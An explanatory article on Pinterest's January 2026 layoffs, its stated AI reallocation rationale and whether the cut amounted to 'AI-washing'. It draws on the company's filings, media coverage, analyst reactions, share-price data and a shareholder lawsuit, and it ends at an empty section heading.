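# Pinterest's January 2026 layoffs and the charge of AI-washing

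## Pinterest before the cut, and what "AI-washing" means

On 27 January 2026 the American image-search and shopping company Pinterest told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in a *Form 8-K*, that it would cut "less than 15%" of its workforce, partly to move resources into roles focused on artificial intelligence (AI). Its shares fell almost 10% that day, according to the trade site PPC Land (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Pinterest cracks down on dissent, fires engineers for an internal layoff tool* that by 4 February the company had dismissed two engineers who created a tool for tracking the layoffs. Journalists and analysts drew Pinterest into a wider argument over "AI-washing", which here means blaming AI for job cuts that have other causes.

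### The company and its advertisers

People use Pinterest to look for pictures of things they might make, wear or buy, and they save the ones they like ("pins") to themed collections ("boards"). The service had 619 million monthly users at the end of 2025. By October 2026 it had 661 million, according to *Pinterest reports solid user growth in Q3* (Hutchinson, 2026). The company is based in San Francisco and employed 5,205 people at the end of September 2025. Deccan Chronicle calculated from that figure, in *Pinterest to Cut 'Less Than 15%' of Staff Amid AI Push*, that the January plan would cut fewer than 780 jobs.

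Pinterest (2026) reported revenue of $4.22 billion for 2025 in its annual proxy statement, and the large majority of it came from advertising. Most of Pinterest's revenue comes from North America. In the last quarter of 2025, the United States and Canada had 105 million of its 619 million users but brought in $979 million of its $1,319 million in revenue, according to the *PINS Q4 2025 Transcript*, the record of a February 2026 call with analysts.

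Pinterest sells advertisers access to an audience that has come to shop. Bill Ready, the chief executive, told analysts that users made more than 80 billion searches a month and that over half of them were commercial. For most of its history the company mainly sold brand advertising, which is meant to make people remember a name. Under Ready it moved towards performance advertising, where advertisers judge their spending by the clicks and sales that follow.

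It began that move with the largest retailers because they could quickly fill the site with a wide range of products. The approach worked for a while, and paid clicks to advertisers rose about fivefold in three years. But it also left Pinterest more dependent on big retail chains than some of its competitors were. When US import tariffs squeezed those chains' margins in 2025, they cut their advertising, which hurt Pinterest more than platforms with a broader mix of customers. The small and medium-sized businesses that its sales staff look after made up only about 15% of revenue, a lower share than Ready saw at other platforms. So by January 2026 Pinterest had a reason unrelated to AI to save money and reorganise its sales force.

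Ready had by then spent about three and a half years remaking the company. He was still chief executive in August 2026, when MediaPost's *Pinterest Focuses On AI Investments In Q2 Earnings Report* (2026) quoted him calling AI "a clear accelerant" for the business. Lee Brown joined as Pinterest's first chief business officer in late January 2026, around the time of the layoffs, to rebuild sales.

### AI at Pinterest by January 2026

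Pinterest already used AI widely when it announced the cut. Machine-learning models rank the pins people see when they open the app. The models learn from what the company calls its Taste Graph, a map of the links that users create among pins, boards, products and retailers. In 2025 Pinterest introduced OmniSage, a model that condenses those links into a single signal for finding and ranking content. Another model, PinFM, draws on a user's whole history of actions for the recommendations on the home page and beside each pin. Ready credited OmniSage with a 4.5% rise in saves across the site and PinFM with a 2.4% rise.

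Visual search lets users search with a picture when they can't find the right words. Pinterest released a set of AI visual search features in May 2025, starting with women's fashion, Chain Store Age reported. Ready claimed that the company's latest models beat leading off-the-shelf models by 30 percentage points on the relevance of their shopping recommendations, though this is the company's own measurement.

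Advertisers use Pinterest's AI through Performance+, a suite of tools that automates much of the work of running a campaign. It can choose the audience, divide up the budget and decide how much to bid for each advertisement. Performance+ first appeared in 2024, according to ETCentric's *Gen AI Among Pinterest Performance+ Advertising Upgrades* (2024), and that October Pinterest extended it to advertisers worldwide and added a feature that generates lifestyle backgrounds for plain product photographs. Pinterest said the tools roughly halved the time it took to create a campaign, and in its early tests most advertisers paid at least 10% less per click or per customer action, according to AdNews' *Pinterest rolls out AI and automation campaign features* (2024). In early 2025 the company added a bidding option that targets the value of the resulting purchases, not just their number.

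Pinterest Assistant was the newest product. Pinterest released a test version in October 2025 to US users aged 18 and over, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *AI brings a personal stylist to Pinterest users*. A user taps a microphone icon and asks for something, such as an outfit for a holiday party, and the app answers aloud and shows pictures of matching products.

Hardly any of this AI did work that Pinterest's own employees had been doing. Employees had not been choosing pins by hand for 619 million people, and the Assistant took over no existing job. Performance+ may leave salespeople with less to do for clients whose campaigns are automated, but it mostly saves advertisers' time. Programming is the most likely case of AI doing employees' work. Ready told analysts that AI generated roughly half of the company's new code, though engineers also decide what to build, review code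 and fix it when it breaks. On the same call, Julia Donnelly, the chief financial officer, said that Pinterest would spend on additional research and development hiring in early 2026 to support its AI efforts.

### How "AI-washing" came to be about layoffs

The term "AI-washing" predates the current wave of layoffs. In July 2017 the research firm Gartner (2017) complained that many software vendors were "AI washing", meaning that they applied the AI label "a little too indiscriminately". It modelled the phrase on "greenwashing", the practice of exaggerating how environmentally friendly a product is. At the time, more than 1,000 vendors described themselves as AI companies or said they used AI in their products, and Gartner worried that buyers could no longer tell them apart and were delaying purchases.

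Regulators began using the word for claims made to investors. In December 2023, Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, warned companies against AI-washing in a conference speech that The Fashion Law quotes in *AI Washing*. Three months later the SEC (2024) announced settled charges against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had claimed to use its clients' data in AI models that predicted which companies would do well, but the SEC found that it had no such capability. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". They paid $225,000 and $175,000 respectively, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's head of enforcement also warned that listed companies' statements about adopting AI could mislead investors.

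Critics had mostly used the term "AI-washing" for companies that claimed to use AI and didn't, but by early 2026 they were also using it for companies that stressed AI when explaining layoffs with more complicated causes, according to Oman Observer's *Did AI take your job, or was your employer 'AI-Washing'?* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article. The article's examples included Pinterest, Amazon and HP. The market research firm Forrester had made a similar complaint in January. In February Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, acknowledged that some companies were blaming AI for unrelated layoffs, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*.

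AI-washing of layoffs means blaming job cuts on AI when the employer made them mainly for other reasons, or before any AI system could do the work. An employer that cuts jobs because sales are poor and then talks about AI is hiding its motive. An employer that honestly believes AI will soon do the work, and cuts too early, may only be too optimistic. Critics often use the term for both, so they aren't always accusing the employer of lying.

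AI-washing about layoffs is also harder to prove than the older kind. An investigator could check whether Delphia had the models it claimed to have. Whether a company's stated reason for layoffs is true depends on what its managers intended, and sometimes on what they expected to happen a year or two later.

### Four explanations for a job cut

AI can lie behind a job cut in three ways, and announcements can easily blur the first two. In *replacement*, an AI system already does the work. In an *anticipatory cut*, the employer expects AI to do it later. Peter Cappelli, a Wharton School professor quoted in Fortune (2026), urged people to read past the headline, because employers often write that they expect AI to cover the work. "Hadn't done it," Cappelli said. "They're just hoping."

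*Reallocation* means cutting a job to spend the money on AI staff, computing or products, whether or not AI ever does the old work. For example, a company could cut its receptionists to pay for data centres even though it still needs receptionists.

AI as a *label* differs from all three because the employer has some ordinary reason for the cut and gives AI as the explanation. Scott Dylan, the founder of a technology fund, told Quartz that the usual reasons are over-hiring during the pandemic, pressure on margins, weaker demand and restructuring. The examples in the table are invented.

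| Explanation | Example | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | An insurer's software has settled routine claims unaided for a year, and the insurer dismisses the clerks who used to settle them. | The system was running before the cut; the losses fall on the tasks it does; output holds up without new hires or contractors. |
| Anticipatory cut | A bank dismisses its translators in March because it expects a system due in the autumn to do their work. | A dated plan, purchase or trial exists, but no working system at the time of the cut. |
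| Reallocation | A publisher closes its events team and spends the salaries on engineers for a recommendation model. | AI hiring or computing costs rise by something like the amount saved. |
| Label | A furniture maker loses its biggest customer, dismisses a tenth of its staff and announces an "AI transformation". | Sales were falling beforehand; the cuts bear no relation to what AI can do; the savings go to profit or debt. |

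Dates are the main way to tell replacement from an anticipatory cut. If the system went live after the people left, the cut was anticipatory, regardless of how well the system later worked. Later events show whether the employer guessed right. A bank that cuts translators in March and rehires them in the winter guessed wrong, though it may have been sincere when it made the cut.

Reallocation and label are much harder to tell apart. A company with disappointing sales that also wants to spend more on AI will show weak revenue before the cut and higher AI spending after it under either explanation. The test is whether the company would have cut the same jobs if it had had no AI plans. Internal budget papers from before the announcement might settle that, but outsiders seldom see them and are left comparing the size of the sales problem with the size of the new spending. This is the difficulty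 with Pinterest, because its stated reason was largely reallocation and its biggest advertisers were pulling back.

People can also explain a single round of cuts in several ways. Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts in the autumn of 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Its chief executive, Andrew Jassy, had written in June 2025 that AI would probably shrink the corporate workforce, which suggests the cuts were made in anticipation of AI's effects. Jassy later backed away from linking job cuts to AI, and the company attributed most of the cuts to reducing bureaucracy. Most analysts, according to the Oman Observer reprint, thought Amazon was freeing money for AI investments such as data centres. These accounts may all be partly true, since different jobs in the same round can be cut for different reasons. The definition of AI-washing therefore needs the word "mainly", and people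 can agree on the facts of a case but still disagree about whether the term applies.

### Terms in Pinterest's filings and accounts

Much of the evidence about Pinterest comes from documents written for investors, which use three specialist terms. A Form 8-K is the report a US listed company must file promptly after certain major events, including a decision to reorganise at significant cost. A restructuring charge is the one-off cost of such a reorganisation, such as severance pay and the cost of ending leases. Pinterest expected its charge to be between $35 million and $45 million, mostly in cash. Adjusted EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (the gradual writing-down of assets), and before other items the company chooses to exclude. Pinterest's exclusions include restructuring charges.

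That exclusion makes a layoff look more profitable, because severance pay does not reduce Adjusted EBITDA, while the savings on salaries increase it. If Pinterest spends those savings on new engineers or rented computing power, the gain disappears, so Adjusted EBITDA is a rough check on whether the money went back into the business or became profit. The check is rough because a company that buys its own servers records most of their cost as depreciation, which Adjusted EBITDA excludes.

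## What Pinterest said about the cut

Pinterest described the layoffs in only two paragraphs of its Form 8-K, under Item 2.05. Companies use this item to report the cost of closing or shrinking part of the business, and the SEC also requires them to explain what led to the decision. Pinterest gave the plan's size and cost in one paragraph and its reasons and deadline in the other. In a longer note, it warned investors that the plan might not work out as expected.

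### Dates, offices and deadline

Pinterest's chief legal officer, Wanji Walcott, signed the company's filing on the plan on Tuesday 27 January. The filing gives Thursday 22 January as the date of the "earliest event reported" but doesn't describe the event. That was most likely the day the board approved the plan, since companies have four business days to report such a decision. Pinterest announced the plan on Monday 26 January. The announcement was probably to employees, because reporters attributed the news to Tuesday's filing.

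Ready told analysts on Pinterest's earnings call of 12 February that he was "not satisfied" with revenue in the last quarter of 2025. That quarter had been over for three weeks by 22 January, so managers almost certainly knew about the weak sales when they settled the plan. The public learned of the layoffs before seeing the results.

The plan also included "office space reductions", which Pinterest did not explain in the filing. The company said it was closing smaller offices connected with businesses it had acquired, according to a Reuters story reprinted in Allwork.Space's *Pinterest Cutting 15% Of Workforce* (2026).

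Pinterest expected to finish the layoffs by 30 September 2026, "subject to local law and consultation requirements". The plan was global, and some countries where Pinterest has offices, including the United Kingdom and Ireland, require employers to consult staff before large-scale redundancies. Employees in the United States could therefore leave within days, while the process took months elsewhere.

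### The three aims

Pinterest wrote that it was making the cuts to support its "transformation initiatives, including but not limited to" three aims, two about AI and one about sales.

One AI aim was "reallocating resources to AI-focused roles and teams that drive AI adoption and execution", which means moving money or posts from some kinds of work to others. "AI adoption" may have meant persuading advertisers to use tools such as Performance+. It may also have meant getting Pinterest's own employees to use AI, in the hope that fewer of them could then do the same work. In that case, some of the cuts were anticipatory.

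Pinterest's other AI aim, "prioritizing AI-powered products and capabilities", also fits reallocation best. It is a choice about what to build. If the company gives a product lower priority, the people working on it may lose their jobs without any AI system taking over their tasks.

The sales aim was "accelerating the transformation of its sales and go-to-market approach". "Go-to-market" means how a company finds customers and sells to them. The aim describes an ordinary reorganisation and doesn't mention AI. Engadget guessed that the new approach would probably promote the company's AI initiatives. Ready gave analysts a different explanation in February. He wanted more business from mid-sized, small and international advertisers, and salespeople with the technical skill to show clients that their advertisements led to purchases. He said Pinterest needed to "restructure and reallocate resources"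 to do this. In the filing, Pinterest had used "reallocating" only for AI.

The sales aim complicates the charge of AI-washing because it is an ordinary reason for layoffs, and Pinterest included it in the filing after the two aims about AI. Briefly's *Pinterest cuts workforce by around 15 percent to focus on AI* noted at the time that only two of the three aims concerned AI. The order of the list doesn't show how many jobs each aim accounted for. If most of the people who left worked in sales, AI was a smaller reason for the cut even though it was listed first.

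Pinterest also acknowledged that it was reducing staff "in the near term" but wrote that it planned to "reinvest in key development areas and strategic opportunities". This supports the view that Pinterest was reallocating money and not just trying to raise profit, because a company that only wanted more profit would have no reason to promise to spend the savings. But Pinterest didn't say how much it would reinvest or when, and it didn't mention AI in that sentence. The wording could cover both new AI engineers and tvScientific, a television advertising company that Pinterest had agreed to buy.

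### What Pinterest left out

Pinterest did not say in the filing that AI was doing the work of the people it dismissed. It also did not say that AI would do their work later, unless "AI adoption" was meant to hint at this.

Axios' *Pinterest layoffs reveal AI cracks in the job market* (2026) said Pinterest had "directly linked cutting human roles to AI". That is accurate if it means Pinterest was cutting jobs to help pay for AI. But Axios contrasted the announcement with earlier signs that AI wasn't causing a jobs crisis, and a reader could easily conclude that software had taken over hundreds of jobs. CBS News' *Pinterest cites artificial intelligence in laying off 15% of workforce* was closer to the filing. It said Pinterest was cutting costs to free up cash for AI teams and products, and to speed up changes in how it sells.

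The omission is some evidence against replacement, though it doesn't rule it out. A company with software that could do several hundred people's jobs would normally want investors to know, since it could maintain its output at a lower cost. Pinterest did report AI savings elsewhere. Ready told analysts in February that Navigator One, its framework for adapting open-source models, cost about 90% less than using a leading model from an outside supplier. In the same prepared remarks, he cited AI-generated code as an example of greater internal efficiency but didn't connect it with the layoffs. However, Pinterest may also have kept quiet because a claim to have replaced people with AI would have upset employees and users.

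Pinterest named no teams in the filing. Neowin's *Pinterest emphasizes focus on AI investments while planning layoffs* took the sales aim to mean that sales and marketing would be cut most. This was a reasonable guess, but a company can also change how it sells by hiring different people or giving its existing staff different clients. A breakdown by team would have helped explain the cut. For example, heavy losses among account managers for large retailers would have pointed to the advertising slump.

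Pinterest gave a restructuring charge of $35 million to $45 million but did not estimate how much the plan would save. Readers in January therefore could not compare the savings with what Pinterest intended to spend on AI.

### How many jobs "less than 15%" meant

Pinterest said it would cut at most 15% of its workforce but didn't give a number of jobs. Journalists calculated their own figures by multiplying 15% by different headcounts.

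CBS News reported that Pinterest had 4,666 employees, citing the financial data company FactSet. Briefly used that figure, which dates from the end of 2024, to estimate that roughly 700 people would lose their jobs. Engadget calculated a maximum of 675 from an April 2025 headcount of 4,500. Reuters gave a more recent count of 5,205 full-time employees in September 2025. Pinterest confirmed a year-end headcount of about 5,200 to the Associated Press, but *Pinterest will lay off 15% of its workforce* (2026) described the number affected only as "hundreds of workers".

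Pinterest had exactly 5,265 employees at the end of 2025. Reporters in January couldn't have taken that number from the company's annual report for 2025, *Form 10-K* (2026), which Pinterest filed with the SEC on 12 February.

| Date of headcount | Employees | 15% of employees | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 4,666 | about 700 | CBS News (headcount only), Briefly |
| April 2025 | 4,500 | 675 | Engadget |
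| September 2025 | 5,205 | about 780 | Allwork.Space |
| End of 2025 | 5,265 | about 790 | Not in the January coverage |

The year-end headcount is the best one to use for the calculation because it is closest to the date of the cut. Outlets that used older headcounts put the maximum number of jobs cut about 90 to 115 too low. Even 790 may be slightly off, since Pinterest gave its percentage for its "workforce", which it may not have counted in the same way as its full-time employees.

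All these numbers are upper limits. On a staff of 5,265, each percentage point is about 53 people, so a 12% cut would have meant about 630 jobs. That is fewer than Engadget's maximum, even though Engadget used the smallest headcount. The estimate therefore depends more on the actual percentage, which Pinterest did not disclose, than on the choice of headcount. The wording suggests a figure in the low teens, since a company planning to cut 8% would probably have written "less than 10%", but this is a guess.

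The expected charge doesn't show how many jobs Pinterest cut. If the whole charge had gone to departing employees, it would have come to about $45,000 to $58,000 each for 780 people, or $90,000 to $115,000 each for half as many. Either amount is believable for a technology company in San Francisco, and part of the charge was for offices.

Many outlets dropped "less than" from their headlines. The Associated Press put "15%" in its headline and "under 15%" in its opening sentence. CBS News opened its article by reporting that Pinterest planned to cut its workforce "by 15%" and quoted the upper limit in the next paragraph. *Pinterest to Lay Off Nearly 15% of Staff in AI Shift* (Jungco, 2026) uses "nearly", which keeps the upper limit but implies that Pinterest would come close to it. The summary under Allwork.Space's headline also drops the upper limit, giving "approximately 780 roles" where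 the Reuters text below it has "less than 780 positions".

Many readers saw the largest possible cut, 15%, reported as the actual one. The usual pressure to keep headlines short is enough to explain this, since an upper limit is awkward to put in a headline and 15% was the only percentage Pinterest had supplied.

Pinterest grew from 4,666 employees to 5,265 during 2025, an increase of 599, or about 13%. A cut of the full 15% would have removed all of that growth and nearly 200 more jobs. Donnelly told analysts in February that operating expenses had risen in the last quarter of 2025 because Pinterest was hiring in research and development and in sales and marketing, partly to enlarge its sales force. Pinterest announced the layoffs within weeks of that hiring. It might have hired too many people, or decided that it had hired the wrong ones for its new plans, but it mentioned neither possibility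 in the filing.

### What Pinterest told employees, reporters and analysts

Ready also explained the cut in a message to employees, writing that Pinterest was "doubling down on an AI-forward approach" and listing "AI-focused roles, teams, and ways of working" as its priorities. The message became public through a LinkedIn post by Bonnie Kate Wolf, a designer who lost her job in the cut. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, quoted her post. LeadDev's *Pinterest fires two engineers for building layoff-tracking tool* (2026) also took Ready's words from a dismissed designer's post, so the two reports don't independently confirm them.

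The quotation is probably accurate anyway. A Pinterest spokesperson told CBS News that the company was making changes to deliver on its "AI-forward strategy", and "AI-forward" is unusual enough to suggest that both statements came from the same prepared messages.

The filing has no direct equivalent of Ready's phrase "ways of working". The phrase suggests that Pinterest expected its remaining employees to work differently, with more help from AI. This is closer to an anticipatory cut than anything the company told investors in January, though Ready didn't say, in the part that became public, that AI would make particular jobs unnecessary.

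The spokesperson told CBS News that the AI strategy "includes hiring AI-proficient talent" and that, "as a result", Pinterest had decided to let some employees go. On this account, Pinterest was replacing some workers with others who had different skills. That is a form of reallocation, because people would still do the work Pinterest wanted done. It is a different claim from saying that a machine can now do the jobs of those who were let go. The spokesperson's statement doesn't explain why Pinterest couldn't train the people it already had.

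Donnelly gave analysts the fullest explanation on 12 February. She described the restructuring as a way to "simplify how we operate, reduce layers, and increase efficiency", so that Pinterest could invest more in AI and in changing how it sells. In the filing, Pinterest hadn't mentioned reducing layers, which usually means removing managers.

She also said Pinterest needed the money because it was buying more capacity on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, and had already made most of the easy savings on its computing costs. She expected these costs to take up a somewhat larger share of revenue in 2026. By saving money elsewhere, Pinterest hoped to keep its Adjusted EBITDA at about 30% of revenue, roughly the same as in 2025, excluding the effect of buying tvScientific. This is Pinterest's clearest case for reallocation, because Donnelly named a growing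 AI expense and presented the restructuring as a way to help pay for it.

Pinterest gave its audiences different but compatible explanations. It told all of them that it was shifting resources towards AI. It also mentioned sales to investors in January, and management layers and profit margins in February. The spokesperson's statement to CBS News and the public part of Ready's email gave only the AI reason, though the rest of the email may have discussed sales. The sales aim was public, since it was in the filing and the Associated Press reported it, but someone who relied on the company's short statement would have thought AI was the whole reason.

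The difference could be innocent, since investors care about the sales force because it brings in the revenue, and a press statement has room for one message. Still, Pinterest chose to make that message AI rather than the problem with its advertisers.

### How far the statements can be trusted

The filing is the strongest evidence of Pinterest's official reason. US securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about important facts, and the SEC had already acted on false claims about AI in its cases against Delphia and Global Predictions. In May, Pinterest's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter repeated the three aims word for word, although by then Pinterest had raised the expected charge to between $59.6 million and $69.6 million.

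The legal risk is smaller than it may appear, however, because failing to reinvest the savings would not by itself have made Pinterest's filing fraudulent. Pinterest classed its strategy and its "reinvestment plans" as forward-looking statements, meaning predictions. US law gives companies considerable protection when such predictions turn out wrong, if they warn investors properly. Pinterest warned, among other things, that the plan might not bring the intended benefits and might make it harder to recruit and keep skilled people.

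The phrase "including but not limited to" also protects Pinterest. If it later emerged that the board had mainly wanted to save money after a poor quarter, the company could reply that it had never claimed to list every reason. Pinterest claimed in the filing only that the cuts would "support" certain aims, which almost any saving can do.

The statements therefore don't show which reason mattered most. If the directors first decided that Pinterest had to cut costs because large retailers were advertising less, and only then agreed to spend some of the savings on AI, that would come close to AI-washing. If they began with the AI plans and looked for jobs to cut to pay for them, it would be plain reallocation. Walcott could have signed the same filing in either case.

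## How investors and analysts reacted

Pinterest's shares fell almost immediately after the filing. By 10:33 a.m. on 27 January, they were down 7.5% at $23.97, their lowest price since the previous April, according to Horner's *Pinterest Stock Gaps Lower After AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026). They closed at $23.41, down 9.61%, according to both Zacks' *Pinterest (PINS) Stock Falls Amid Market Uptick* (2026) and Rosen Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026). The complaint gives the fall as $2.49, which means they had closed at $25.90 the day before. PPC Land reports that they dropped "from $23.57", which can't be the previous close.

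### Fourteen trading days

| Date | Closing price | Change on the day | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January | $25.90 | – | Last close before the filing |
| 27 January | $23.41 | −9.61% | Pinterest files its plan |
| 28 January | $22.54 | −3.7% | – |
| 3 February | $20.77 | −5.59% | Technology shares fall generally |
| 12 February | $18.54 | – | Pinterest reports results after the close |
| 13 February | $15.42 | −16.83% | Several brokerages downgrade the shares |

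The prices for 28 January and 3 February come from Zacks' *Why Pinterest (PINS) Dipped More Than Broader Market Today* (2026) and *Pinterest (PINS) Falls More Steeply Than Broader Market* (2026). The prices for 26 January and 12 February are the next day's close plus that day's fall in dollars.

HSBC lowered its rating on Pinterest's shares from "buy" to "hold" on 30 January. The shares' drop on 3 February came on a poor day for technology companies in general. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday, 2/3/2026* (2026) listed software firms and other companies likely to lose out to AI competitors among those that pulled the market down.

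On 12 February Pinterest forecast lower sales than analysts expected, and its shares fell more than 18% in late trading, according to Reuters' *Pinterest forecasts downbeat revenue as it battles for digital ad dollars* (2026). The next day the shares fell as low as $13.84, their lowest price since April 2020, before recovering a little, according to Lapshin's *Pinterest shares fall to 6-year low after report. Analysts downgrade* (2026).

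The shares lost $10.48, or 40%, in 14 trading days. They fell $2.49 on the day of the layoffs and $3.12 on the day after the results. Nearly half the loss came on the other twelve days, so it would be a mistake to treat the whole decline as a reaction to the layoffs.

The share price later recovered, then fell again. It was $23.47 in late August, slightly above the close on the day of the filing, according to Google (2026). TradeDirect's *Pinterest Rg-A* (2026) gives $16.90 for 24 November, and *Pinterest Inc (PINS)* (2026), on Investing.com's UK site, gives $20.84 for 5 December. By then investors had seen three more sets of quarterly results, so these prices are very weak evidence of what they thought of the January plan.

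### The reasons analysts gave

Analysts at three banks took the cut as a sign of weak sales. RBC saw it as "foreshadowing a revenue shortfall", and Wells Fargo called it a "cautious early read on '26 revenue outlook". HSBC wrote of Pinterest's strategy: "we hate to say it, but it's not working." These quotations reached the public through a shareholder lawsuit, which PPC Land's *Pinterest sued over tariffs* (2026) summarised. The shareholders' lawyers had reason to pick remarks that suited their case, so these three may not be typical of what analysts wrote that week.

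However, a separate AskTraders report on HSBC's downgrade supports the quotation. According to the report, HSBC disliked how abruptly Pinterest had announced the layoffs, just before its results and after a hiring spree, and suspected that the company was preparing for a weaker few months. The bank lowered its price target, the price it expected the shares to reach, from $34.50 to $24.90.

HSBC may have given the timing too much weight. Once the board had approved the plan, probably on 22 January, Pinterest could not have waited until its 12 February results to report it, although the board could have voted later.

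Jeremy Goldman, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, had a different objection. PPC Land quoted him as saying that the cuts looked "more defensive than strategic" because Pinterest had shown neither clear savings nor a concrete way for AI to bring in revenue. Two weeks later Reuters reported that investors had viewed the cut as "defensive rather than bold". Reuters named no investors, and its wording is close to Goldman's, so both reports may reflect only his opinion. It is also unclear whether "defensive" meant that Pinterest was protecting its profits from weak advertising or that it was trying to catch up with competitors in AI.

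At least seven brokerages downgraded the shares on 13 February, according to Financial Modeling Prep's *Pinterest shares plunge as weak revenue outlook sparks analyst downgrades* (2026). The brokerages mostly blamed advertising and competition. Citi moved from "buy" to "neutral" because it expected tariffs and weak advertising from some industries to keep hurting profit, DigitalToday reported. Invezz's *Citi sees 3 major risks in Pinterest stock's path to recovery* (2026) also listed upheaval in the sales force from the January plan among the risks. Evercore ISI, an investment bank, called Pinterest's fundamentals "clearly deteriorating", according to Asianet Newsable's *Pinterest's fundamentals are clearly deteriorating, say analysts* (2026).

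Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies argued that competition from AI was an immediate threat to Pinterest even if the technology stopped improving, Lapshin reported. Shoppers can already ask a chatbot to find a product and buy it there, without first looking through pictures on Pinterest. An investor who shared this worry might have thought Pinterest's AI spending was too small or too late, rather than wasteful.

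Not everyone opposed the plan. DigitalToday, relaying a CNBC report, said Goldman Sachs expected tariffs and weak consumer spending to hurt in the short term but considered automation and a wider range of advertisers key to long-term growth. Rothschild Redburn later downgraded the shares, partly because of Pinterest's "limited cost discipline", according to AllMind AI's *Rothschild downgrades Pinterest stock rating on ad business concerns* (2026). The bank expected operating expenses to grow by 11% a year. Given its concern about costs, it probably did not object to layoffs as such.

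Most analysts continued to recommend the shares. A month before the February results, 31 rated them "buy" and 10 "hold". After the downgrades, 23 rated them "buy", 17 "hold" and one "sell", according to FactSet figures that Lapshin cited.

### Elliott and the shareholders who sued

On 3 March 2026 Pinterest announced that Elliott Investment Management, a hedge fund known for pressing companies to change, would invest $1 billion in the company. Elliott already owned 4.8% of Pinterest, a stake worth about $725 million in December 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *Elliott commits additional $1bn to Pinterest, backs $3.5bn buyback plan*. Marc Steinberg, an Elliott partner and Pinterest board member, expressed "strong conviction" in the company's direction as it invested in AI-powered visual search, MediaPost's *Pinterest's AI Future Attracts $1B Investment* (2026) reported. Ready called the deal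 "a strong vote of confidence".

The terms of Elliott's $1 billion investment make it a cautious show of confidence in Pinterest. Elliott bought convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes pay 1.75% interest a year until March 2031, and Elliott can convert them at about $22.72 a share, 30% above the price before the announcement, according to RTTNews' *Pinterest secures $1 bln Elliott investment, authorizes $3.5 bln buyback program* (2026). If the shares never reach that price, Elliott still gets its money back unless Pinterest defaults.

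Pinterest planned to use the $1 billion to buy back its own shares rather than spend it on AI, as part of about $2 billion of repurchases by the middle of the year, according to Davis Polk's *Elliott Investment Management $1 billion strategic investment in Pinterest* (2026). The shares rose nearly 5% in early trading on the news. A buyback normally lifts a share price, so nobody can tell whether Steinberg's praise for the AI work contributed. Steinberg was also a director, so he was defending a strategy he helped oversee.

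Another shareholder, Ivan Uziel, filed a class action against Pinterest, Ready and Donnelly on 30 March 2026, accusing them of misleading investors about how well the company could withstand tariffs. The lawyers argue that the truth came out in three stages: a weak forecast in November 2025, the layoffs in January and the results in February. According to Rosen Law Firm's account of the complaint, Pinterest's advertising troubles were serious enough to make a restructuring likely, and the executives hid this. That would make the layoffs a result of poor advertising sales.

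This is an allegation, and shareholders have a financial reason to make it. To win damages, they must connect the fall in the share price to something Pinterest concealed, not just to dislike of an AI strategy. The law firm Labaton, in *In re Pinterest, Inc. Securities Litigation*, puts investors' losses from the three disclosures at $4.4 billion.

### How much of the fall was about Pinterest

Share prices move every day for reasons that have nothing to do with the company concerned. Economists use an *event study* to separate the effect of a piece of news from everything else. They estimate how the share would have moved without the news and subtract that from how it actually moved:

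abnormal return = actual return − expected return

The simplest estimate of the expected return is the market's return that day. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose 0.41% on 27 January, so Pinterest's abnormal return was −9.61 − 0.41, or about −10.0 percentage points. A fuller calculation multiplies the market's return by the share's *beta*, which measures how much the share usually moves when the market moves. Twelve Data gives Pinterest a beta of 0.88, which hardly changes the result because the market moved little that day.

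Similar companies make a better comparison because news about online advertising affects them all. Reddit and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, both earn most of their revenue from advertising. Zacks' *Reddit Inc. (RDDT) Stock Drops Despite Market Gains* (2026) and *Snap (SNAP) Stock Slides as Market Rises* (2026) report how their share prices moved on the same day.

| Comparison | Its move on 27 January | Pinterest's abnormal return (percentage points) |
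|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | +0.41% | −10.0 |
| Nasdaq composite (many technology shares) | +0.91% | −10.5 |
| Snap | −1.32% | −8.3 |
| Reddit | −8.11% | −1.5 |
| Average of Snap and Reddit | −4.7% | −4.9 |

How to interpret investors' reaction depends heavily on Reddit, which had bad news of its own. Fintool's *Reddit Stock Tumbles 9% as Analyst Warns of Slowing Growth* (2026) reports that an analyst at Cleveland Research had downgraded Reddit after finding that large US advertisers were lowering their spending forecasts for 2026. An AI agent wrote that article, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, investors heard two warnings on the same morning, and some may have sold Pinterest because of the one about advertisers, since Pinterest depends on large retailers.

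Snap's small fall suggests that investors were not selling shares in advertising companies generally. The effect of Pinterest's own news was therefore probably well above 1.5 points, though perhaps below 10. Data from two companies can't support a more exact estimate.

Pinterest's shares are also volatile. The standard deviation of their daily moves, a measure of their usual spread, has been 3.857% since 2019, according to Ticker League's *Pinterest (PINS)* (2026). A fall of 10 percentage points is about 2.6 times that and clearly unusual. A fall of 4.9 points is only 1.3 times that and could easily happen without important news. However, the long-run figure includes the large moves after quarterly results, so it makes a fall on an ordinary day look less unusual than it was.

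Pinterest's shares fell further over a longer period, losing 19.8% between the closes of 26 January and 3 February, while the S&P 500 lost about 0.5%. This drop is less useful for judging the reaction to the layoffs because the period also includes HSBC's downgrade and a sell-off of companies that investors thought likely to lose from AI.

The cost of the restructuring was too small to explain the January fall in Pinterest's share price. Pinterest had about 665 million shares in April, according to Twelve Data, so a drop of $2.49 removed roughly $1.7 billion from its market value. The company announced a restructuring charge of $35 million to $45 million, or five to seven cents a share, for costs such as severance pay and empty offices. Even the smaller abnormal return of 4.9 points would be worth over $800 million, around twenty times the charge. Investors must therefore have lowered their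 expectations of Pinterest's future profits.

### Dislike of the AI plan, or fear about sales

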